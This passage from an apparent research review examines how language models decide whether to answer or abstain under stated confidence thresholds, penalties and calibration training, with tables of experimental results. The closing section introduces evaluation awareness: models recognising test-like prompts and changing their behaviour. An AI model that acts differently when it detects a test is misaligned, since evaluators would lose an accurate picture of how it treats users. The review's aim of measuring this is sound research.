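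All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would still have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. That may well be right, but a model would lose just as many points if it correctly judged an answer to be 60% likely and gave it anyway.

There is some evidence that the models could have made better decisions with what they knew. In another condition, each model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With the rule stated and a penalty of 1, this prevented some wrong answers that the models had otherwise given, raising GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

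An instruction about abstaining can have a much larger effect than a numerical penalty. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained only the question, and on 1.5% when it was instructed never to abstain. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The older o4-mini, which rarely abstained under either prompt, had a higher accuracy score than GPT-5-mini on the questions alone, but a lower one when both models were instructed to guess.

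### Small open models respond to the rule but not to its threshold

Moon used the same wording with 12 versions of four open models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment varied both the stated threshold and whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", in every combination. The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which models abstained, for the released version of each model, the average of all 12 versions and one of the additional models.

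| Model | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | Extra line, no rule | Extra line, 50% | Extra line, 75% | Extra line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Average of 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
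| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |

Average abstention rose from 4% to 24% when the prompt stated a rule, but the increase came mostly from one family. Abstention rose by 68 points in the released OLMo 3 model and by only 4 to 7 points in the other three. An average across models can therefore be a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

Adding a line that told models what to reply if they abstained had a far larger effect. At a 75% threshold, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%, and even when the prompt stated no rule, it raised abstention from 4% to 54%. The line also restricted the form of the reply, but the option to abstain is the more likely cause. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, while simply permitting models to say "I don't know" raised it to 55%.

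With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points. This may be partly because abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. But abstention also fell without the line, where it had plenty of room to rise. Four other models also had room, since they abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

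A model can look cautious because it abstains often, yet still choose poorly which questions to answer. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, the released OLMo 3 model abstained 88% of the time at the 75% threshold, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

### Decisions that no fixed belief can explain

A flat average could hide sensible behavior on individual questions, so Moon also compared decisions on the same question across thresholds. A model that thinks its answer is 70% likely to be right should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. At 40% confidence it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. No confidence level justifies abstaining at 50% and answering at 90%.

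Without the extra line, the models made at least one such reversal on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds from 50% to 99%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for a version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3 model. The low rates do not indicate good behavior, because a model that answers almost everything has few chances to reverse itself.

These reversals are strong evidence against the models comparing a stable probability with the stated threshold, but they do not prove that the models ignore the threshold. The number in the prompt might change the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, or the model might be so evenly balanced between answering and abstaining that a trivial change in the text changes its decision. The second explanation is quite plausible for OLMo 3. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at the 75% threshold, the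 released model made the same decision all five times for only 45% of the questions, compared with 82% for OLMo 2.

With the line naming "I abstain", reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. Here the flat abstention rate could in principle be rational. The released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, and when the prompt made it answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. A model that gave each of these answers less than a 50% chance of being right would also abstain on them at every higher threshold. It would be underconfident about the easier questions but still following the rule.

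### Supplying the probability

If a model fails to follow the threshold because it can't judge its own answers, telling it how likely an answer is to be right should fix the problem. Moon tested this on 50 questions. The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was right, and the rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

When the stated probability is 60% to 85%, the rule requires answering at a threshold of 50% and abstaining at 90%. When it is 20%, 40% or 95%, the right decision is the same at both thresholds. The score is the shift towards abstaining for the first set of probabilities minus the shift for the second, which removes any general effect of mentioning a higher number. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1. The average of 0.037, reported earlier, means the threshold made almost no difference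 even when the models didn't have to estimate anything.

The released OLMo 3 model came closest to following the rule. Without a rule, it was equally likely to give or withhold an answer with a stated 33% probability of being right. This point of indifference rose to 55% at a threshold of 50%, but only to 68% at a threshold of 90%. The model would therefore usually give an answer it was told was 80% likely to be right, even when told to abstain below 90%. In the three versions of Tulu 3, the point of indifference fell as the threshold rose.

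The low average is somewhat less bad than it looks, for two reasons. A model scores far below 1 if its thresholds are in the right places but its decisions change only gradually around them. Moon calculates a score of 0.22 for one such gradual response and 0.05 for an even more gradual one. The decisions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on the models' own P(True) as on the probability in the prompt.

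The models did better when the prompt described a quiz answer without showing a question. The average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. The models could therefore apply the rule to some extent, but mostly failed to do so when given a real question and their own answer. According to Moon, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, where they gave frontier models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. Those models refused more as the penalty grew, but the increase was too small to maximise their score. They chose better when they only had to decide whether to answer, or when the prompts split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

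Passing the supplied-probability test doesn't guarantee that a model will follow thresholds on its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they were given real questions with "I abstain" as an option, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4.

### Deciding what counts as an abstention

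A model can avoid answering without saying so. If asked who won an award, it might describe the award and recommend checking the official website. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted a reply as an abstention if it contained no real attempt at an answer. The phrase-matching program checked only the first sentence for wording such as "I don't know" and counted every reply without it as an attempt.

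At the 75% threshold, both methods classified the same 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the language model identified a further 7.7% that the program missed. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were undeclared ones that the program missed. For one experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, the language model classified 20% of replies as abstentions, compared with 1% for the program.

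The score can change a great deal depending on which replies are coded as abstentions. On the same 1,000 replies from the released OLMo 3 model, the average score at a penalty of 3 was −0.23 with the language-model grader and −0.54 with a score based on declared abstentions. Nearly all of the gap came from 143 replies that the first method treated as abstentions and the second as answers.

Some of the conclusions also changed with the grader. Moon compared how often models answered when their stated confidence was above the threshold and when it was below. With the main grader, a language model, they answered 6.2 percentage points more often when it was above, a weak effect in the right direction. With the program, they answered 3.2 points less often on average. The reversal rate, already low in three of the families, fell to 2.3% or less because the program identified almost no abstentions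 that could be reversed. The language-model grader is more trustworthy, since a second language model agreed with it on 97.5% of decisions about whether a response was an abstention.

When the prompt named "I abstain" as a reply, the two methods disagreed on only 0.4% of replies. Phrase matching would therefore find nearly all the abstentions after such a test prompt, but it would miss many after a plain question. A comparison with ordinary use based on phrase matching would then exaggerate the effect of the test prompt.

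### The thresholds that GPT-4o applies

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that instructed thresholds had a clear effect on larger models. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into multiple choice and first measured each model's confidence in its answer from token probabilities, using a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. They used separate questions to rescale those probabilities to match accuracy. In another prompt, they added a fifth option, abstaining, and told the model to choose it if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

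GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and it abstained more on questions where its earlier confidence had been low. The study's fitted equation gives the threshold $T$ at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain, given a measured confidence of $C$, both in percent. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it is

$$T=1.80\,C-97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would be evenly split between answering and abstaining when the threshold equaled its confidence ($T=C$). At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was evenly split at a threshold of only about 46%. Solving GPT-4o's equation for $C$ gives the confidence it needed at each stated threshold.

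| Threshold in the prompt | Confidence at which GPT-4o answers half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 75% | 96% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious at low thresholds. According to Moon's summary of the results, it abstained on 47% of questions when instructed to abstain only below 10% confidence. Kalai and colleagues found the opposite at high thresholds, where leading models answered too often. GPT-4o's shift from abstaining to answering was also gradual, so near the transition it would often answer one question and decline another with the same confidence.

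The same instruction hardly worked on Gemma 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention, so the effect didn't depend on one particular wording. But the chosen prompt was a favourable one, and a typical prompt could have much less effect.

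When the prompt offered the fifth option without a threshold and warned that it was "better to be safe than sorry", GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of all questions when it had to answer every one. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right. Withholding them would have lost it points under a penalty of 1 but gained it points under a penalty of 3.

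### Rewarding abstention and penalising errors

Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining separately from the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns $R$ points, a wrong one loses $L$ and abstaining earns $A$, answering is better when

$$p>\frac{L+A}{R+L}$$

The study's standard scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 70%. The study also tested some extreme point values with GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The model gave a best guess even when it abstained, so it is possible to count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

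| Points for right, wrong and abstaining | Answer if chance of being right is above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had essentially no effect on GPT-5 mini, although it raised the confidence needed to justify answering almost to 100%. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but not large enough. Saying "I don't know" then earned 40 points whether or not the model knew the answer, so it should always have abstained, but it still gave two thirds of the right answers it had. The model seems to respond to how attractive the prompt makes abstention look without calculating the expected score.

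This agrees with the flat response to penalties in RiskEval, which also included GPT-5 mini. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) includes a survey of how 11 models respond to stated penalties, and Moon lists it among the studies in which models only partly adjusted their abstention to the stakes.

Permission to abstain had a much stronger effect, though its size varied by model. When Zong and colleagues asked only for an answer, each of their three main models answered at least 96% of the PopQA questions. When they also allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share answered fell to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

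Asking for a confidence number can instead make a model answer more often. With payoffs and principles in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions without a confidence request and 56% with one. Its abstentions were also better targeted at questions it would have got wrong. The share of wrong answers it withheld exceeded the share of right answers it withheld by 30 points without the request and by 44 points with it. A request for confidence can therefore change whether a model answers, even if it rarely changes the answer when the model has to give one.

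### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording on similar questions, and none of the four released models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas all four leading models did. Size is unlikely to be the only reason, because OLMo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, abstained on 66% or 67% of questions at every threshold from 50% to 90%. The leading models are newer and have had more training in reasoning and following instructions, and no study has separated those factors.

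Wording also matters. In the experiments where abstention rose clearly with the stakes, models were given the threshold itself. The penalty had little effect in RiskEval and the payoff experiment, where models were given points and had to work out the threshold. Models may be able to follow a threshold but not derive one, although Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance when they tried a version with error penalties on a small scale. A direct test would give the same leading models the same questions with the threshold, the points or both.

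The most important difference is probably how a prompt offers abstention, and even an answer template can matter. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini only the question, it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions. Zong and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA Verified with no scoring rule in the prompt, and it answered every question. However, they required replies to begin with "Answer:" and set the model's reasoning to minimal, and either change could have removed the abstentions. Both studies called their condition a baseline, but only the first resembles what a user would type. An experimenter who treated the second as ordinary use would conclude that GPT-5 mini never abstains unless the prompt offers the option.

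Some of the disagreement is also over what counts as following the rule. If abstention rises from 10% to 20% when it should have risen to 70%, one researcher can report that the model responds to the stakes and another that it does not. Results would be easier to compare if researchers reported the abstention rate, how that rate changes with the threshold, and the accuracy of the answers given.

### A changed belief or a changed willingness to answer

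A rise in abstention can mean that the model has become less sure of its answers or that it now demands more certainty before giving them. Suppose a model thinks that half of its answers are 80% likely to be right and the other half 60%, and it answers whenever the chance is above 50%. If a prompt raises the threshold to 75%, the model will withhold the second half. If the prompt instead lowers every belief by 15 points and the threshold stays at 50%, the model will withhold the same answers. Only the second change affects calibration, so we can't determine from abstentions alone whether calibration has changed.

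To tell whether a prompt about abstaining changes a model's confidence or how the model uses it, the experimenter needs a measure of confidence taken before the prompt mentions abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* includes such a measure for GPT-4o. A statistical model that predicted GPT-4o's decisions from the instructed threshold alone had a fit of 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding GPT-4o's earlier confidence raised the fit to 0.24, which suggests that the threshold mainly changed how GPT-4o used its confidence. Its beliefs also changed somewhat, since its earlier choice was still the most probable of the four answers in only 81.6% of cases under the threshold prompt.

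Measuring confidence under the threshold prompt would have been misleading. Once abstaining was an option, the probabilities of the four answers already reflected the decision to abstain, and knowing the threshold added little to them. An experimenter who treated those probabilities as the model's beliefs would conclude that a strict threshold makes it doubt its answers, when the threshold may only have moved probability from the answers to abstaining.

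In the same study, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly. They took the model's internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and subtracted its activity on questions where the preference was weak. They then added or removed the resulting pattern while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence shifting from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to decisions.

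This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and can be adjusted, but weaker evidence that it is the model's belief about whether its answer is right. The researchers defined the pattern by the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so it could partly reflect willingness to abstain. Their measure of shifted confidence also included the probability of abstaining, so it is less surprising that shifted confidence accounted for a large share of the effect. Repeating the experiment with a pattern derived from a prompt without an abstention option would be a cleaner test.

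Moon instead had a program decide whether to answer or abstain. Each model answered every question, and the program released the answer only if its P(True), recalibrated on graded questions, was above the threshold. The table compares the program's decisions with the models' own decisions when the prompt named "I abstain" as a possible reply.

| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Accuracy of those answers | Answered, program decides | Accuracy of those answers |
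|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At the 50% threshold, the program scored clearly better because the models had withheld many answers that were more likely right than wrong. Their P(True) was informative enough to identify those answers, so at least part of the failure came from how the models decided whether to answer, not from how well they could judge their own knowledge. At 75%, the scores did not clearly differ.

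The program's advantage depended on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied the 75% threshold to PopQA, the program released 29% of the answers and scored worse than always abstaining. The same confidence corresponded to lower accuracy on the harder questions, so even a rule that applied the threshold exactly would have answered too many of them.

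## Training on scored confidence and its effect on unscored prompts

Training can change a model's caution permanently, rather than for one reply as a prompt does. The developer scores thousands of replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If this teaches a model to judge its own answers better, users could benefit without mentioning confidence. But the training prompts usually include a request for confidence or a stated threshold, so the model might learn to be careful only when a prompt contains such text.

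### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

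At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score alone, the best confidence to state is $p$. Stating it gives an expected reward of $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

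Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scoring rules can work the same way, but the logarithmic score can't. With that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table compares the new reward with the usual one and shows the effect of telling the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence.

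| Reward in training | Told to analyse uncertainty in the test | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward had a much larger effect than the instruction. It also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.50 to 0.68 on the other datasets, so the model did more than lower its confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed. But all four rows come from prompts that asked for confidence, so they can't show whether the model's ordinary replies improved.

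### Training on every possible confidence number

Reinforcement learning scores only the confidence numbers a model states, so a model that nearly always says 95% gets little chance to learn what reward 40% would have earned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes first using supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, to change its usual confidence numbers before reinforcement learning starts.

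Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem by scoring all the possible numbers at once. After the model has answered, they read the probability $\pi_i$ that it assigns to each confidence from 0 to 100 and calculate the tokenized Brier loss:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}\pi_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of stating 90% confidence and a 30% chance of stating 50%. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642 if the answer is wrong and 0.082 if it is right. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The expected loss is lowest when the model always states the number closest to its true chance of being right, so nobody has to supply a correct confidence for each question.

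Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across HotpotQA and four other datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

They also asked models trained on percentages to describe their confidence as high, medium or low, and these models still achieved a better AUROC than models trained by two earlier methods. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than when to write particular digits. Li and colleagues report that the benefit also extends to implicit expressions of confidence, which are closer to ordinary use if the model hedges without being told to.

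### Why models trained on thresholds ignored them

Developers can instead train a model to decide whether to answer or abstain. They put a confidence threshold $t$ in each training prompt and give a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer.

Explicit Risk Thresholding, an early method, varied the risk threshold from prompt to prompt, but the trained model made errors at nearly the same rate at every threshold. Its developers attributed this to noise from mixing so many thresholds.

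*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports only slightly more success. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a stated penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 points for a wrong answer. Its abstention rate varied by just 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 percentage points across models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. This suggests that the varying penalties acted partly as noise around their average.

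*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to a routine step in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each reply. The table shows what happens when six of eight replies are right and two are wrong.

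| Value for a right answer and a wrong one | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 and −1 | 1 and −9 |
| After subtracting the average | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2.5 and −7.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 0.58 and −1.73 | 0.58 and −1.73 |

The division removes the effect of the larger penalty. The same happens in any group with two kinds of outcome, and a group with only one kind produces no training signal. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

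This may not explain the weak result for mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their logic-puzzle models with a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division. If they used it for mathematics too, something else must have caused the weak result. Another problem that He and colleagues identified could be the cause. Without the division, the largest penalties can dominate training.

### What changed in October 2026

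He and colleagues removed the division and multiplied all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. Using the same positive factor for all three leaves the best decision unchanged but keeps high thresholds from dominating. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 and −9 when $b$ is 0, and 0.1 and −0.9 when $b$ is 1. They raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 to give the model a strong signal early in training and stable updates later.

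Their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, abstention was again nearly the same at every threshold, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

They also compared a 30-billion-parameter model with one trained using the reward of Damani and colleagues. The second model states a confidence, so an external rule withheld its answer whenever that confidence was below the threshold. At a threshold of $t$, a right answer earns $1-t$ points, a wrong answer loses $t$, and abstaining scores zero. The table shows scores averaged over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%.

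| Test | Trained for correctness only | Stated confidence and external rule | Trained on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| HotpotQA | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.258 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 0.026 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |
| Average of all eight tests | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.188 |

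Training on thresholds gave the best average at this size, although the confidence-trained model did better at 4 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, the threshold-trained model's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of one percentage point, even between 90% and 95%, which was outside the training range. The confidence-trained model stated only multiples of 10%, so an external rule applied to its stated confidence would give the same results at thresholds of 81% and 89%.

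On SimpleQA Verified, the model lost fewer points mainly by abstaining more often, with little sign that it could tell which obscure facts it knew. On average, the accuracy of its answers was 37 percentage points below the stated threshold, which implies that only about 9% of the answers it gave were right. That is close to the 8% it got right when it had to answer every question.

He and colleagues also set a looser goal than following the threshold on each question. They wanted the overall accuracy of the answers given to be at least $t$. Suppose half of a model's answers are certain to be right and the other half each have an 85% chance of being right. Giving all of them would meet a 90% target, with an expected accuracy of 92.5%, but the model's expected reward is higher if it withholds the second half.

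In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. They also trained a control version with the same varying thresholds in its prompts but a reward that always used 75%. The comparison between this control and a version whose reward matched the prompt was inconclusive.

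Terven and colleagues used the same reward as He and colleagues with $b$ fixed at 1, a setting that also failed to separate the thresholds when He and colleagues tested it. They also trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the newer method.

A separate selector, a copy of the model trained to predict whether a proposed answer was right, worked better. On TriviaQA, it released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Filtering by the original model's recalibrated P(True) released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored lower than always abstaining. In ordinary use, a selector has a clear advantage because it can check an answer even if the user's prompt doesn't mention confidence.

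### Removing or rewording the trained cue

Most tests of these methods used the same kind of cue as training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), for example, added the same request for a number between 0 and 1 to the training and evaluation prompts.

| Training method | Cue in the training prompts | What the tests changed |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Request for confidence | The instruction to analyse uncertainty, and the dataset |
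| Li and colleagues | Request for a percentage | The form of the confidence, and the dataset |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Request for a number | The model and its size |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Permission to abstain, with a stated penalty in one version | The penalty and the dataset |
| He and colleagues | Stated threshold | The threshold and the dataset |
| Terven and colleagues | Stated threshold | The threshold and the dataset |
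| Moon | Stated threshold in half of the prompts | The threshold, its wording and whether there was one |

All the tests that He and colleagues report state a threshold, including a threshold of zero to make the model answer everything. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained at a single penalty are promising candidates for a test without cues. On mathematics, the model trained with a penalty of 10 answered 2.75% of problems wrongly, compared with 11.4% for the model trained without a penalty. The model trained with the penalty might stay this cautious when the prompt doesn't mention one, but its training prompt also included permission to abstain, which a user's question would not.

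Moon's experiments come closest to a direct test. Moon trained the released OLMo 3 7B model on 2,276 trivia questions, each in four versions. The training examples always included an answer when the prompt had no rule or told the model never to abstain. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, they included an answer only if the original model's recalibrated P(True) was above that threshold.

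The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold and none at 90%. At 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should have made it answer more. At 75%, also new, it answered 1%. The training examples may partly explain these results, because only 3.3% of those with a 90% threshold contained an answer.

Moon then reworded the rule for the 75% threshold. The table gives the share of questions answered, with the range over three training runs.

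| Wording of the rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wording used in training | 38% | 1% |
| The same, after "Keep your reply to a few words." | 97% | 93–94% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure" | 93% | 30–47% |
| A penalty of 3 points, with no threshold stated | 42% | 32–39% |
| Say "I don't know" if the probability is below 75% | 2% | 1–2% |

Asking for a short answer almost completely cancelled the learned abstention, even though the threshold was still in the prompt. This matters in ordinary use because people often ask for short answers. But the model had learned to respond to more than one exact wording, since training also made it much more cautious after "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure". With point penalties, it answered about as often for a penalty of 4 as for a penalty of 1.

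Training on four thresholds removed much of the unevenness in how the model responded to their values. In a single run, the share of questions answered fell from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and decisions on individual questions almost never reversed. But the brevity line brought the share answered at 75% back up to 93%. A model can therefore respond smoothly to the number in a familiar prompt and still abstain much less when the wording changes. The results of He and colleagues on finely spaced thresholds do not rule out this possibility.

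Training did not increase abstention on prompts without a threshold. After the original training on two thresholds, abstention fell by 6.6 percentage points on plain questions and by 1.6 points when the prompt only gave permission to say "I don't know". The model would therefore have abstained every time in a test with a 90% threshold, but would have been slightly more willing than before to answer a plain question. However, the training included examples that explicitly taught the model to answer plain questions. The results show that a developer can confine caution to prompts with a threshold, but not what would have happened without those examples.

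The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen 75% threshold, training raised the model's average score on the penalty scale from −0.054 to 0.088, which is better than always abstaining. This was one run on 500 questions with the same wording as in training, so it is evidence that the method can teach a threshold rule, but not that the model will still follow the rule when the prompt is reworded.

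Moon also trained the two models to state better confidence numbers. In two of the three OLMo runs, the trained model gave 29% confidence for nearly every answer. Its Brier score improved because the original model had been far too confident, but the new confidence numbers were almost useless for finding errors. The Qwen model learned to use 14 different values, and withholding its answers below 75% confidence gave a positive score.

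### Self-knowledge or a learned format

These results could mean that training improves a model's knowledge of its own uncertainty, or that it teaches the model how to respond to a type of prompt. The gains on new datasets and with new confidence labels support the first interpretation, while the effect of the brevity line supports the second.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that a model has a signal of its uncertainty before calibration training, and that the training mainly improves how its late layers turn that signal into a stated confidence. A model like this would give informative numbers when asked, but there would be little reason to expect the training to change its ordinary replies.

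A model's confidence could be informative because the model has learned which questions are hard for language models in general, rather than because it knows about itself. To test this, Moon trained each model on labels derived from the other model's confidence, with the same number of answers and abstentions. If a model learns about itself, its own labels should work better than the other model's. They did for Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.020 points per question, but the source of the labels made no difference for OLMo 3. Moon therefore describes what OLMo 3 learned as a sense of difficulty.

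To check whether calibration training affects the answers ordinary users get, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for calibration and the other only for correctness. Every training prompt would include a request for confidence. The developer would then test both copies on new questions with the same request, a differently worded request and no request.

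On the plain questions, the developer should compare how often each copy hedges when it is wrong and when it is right. Suppose the correctness-only copy hedges in 20% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. The table shows what different results for the other copy would mean.

| Hedged wrong answers | Hedged right answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | Better recognition of errors carries over to plain questions |
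| 50% | 45% | The model mostly hedges more, whether right or wrong |
| 20% | 15% | The learned behavior does not appear without a request |

If the last result occurred, a higher AUROC than the correctness-only copy on the reworded request would mean that the model had learned something general about its answers but expressed it only when asked. If the advantage disappeared with the new wording, the model had probably learned a response to the original format. To assess abstentions, the developer also needs to make the model answer the questions it declined and check how many of those answers are wrong.

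Neither copy should see plain questions during training. If the training examples teach a model to answer plain questions directly, as Moon's did, a lack of hedging may only reflect those examples.

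## Prompts that look like tests without saying so

A prompt can look like an exam without mentioning confidence, scores or penalties. A user might type "who got the ieee rosenblatt award in 2010", while a benchmark might print "Question 12", the same question as a full sentence, and "Answer:" on a new line. If the benchmark's layout leads a model to guess more or hedge less, the results will not reflect how it answers users.

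Studies of evaluation awareness make three separate claims: that a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, that its output mentions being tested, and that its behaviour changes as a result. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others, because a model could detect a test and answer as usual, or change its answers because of an exam layout without detecting a test.

### Asking models whether a transcript came from a test

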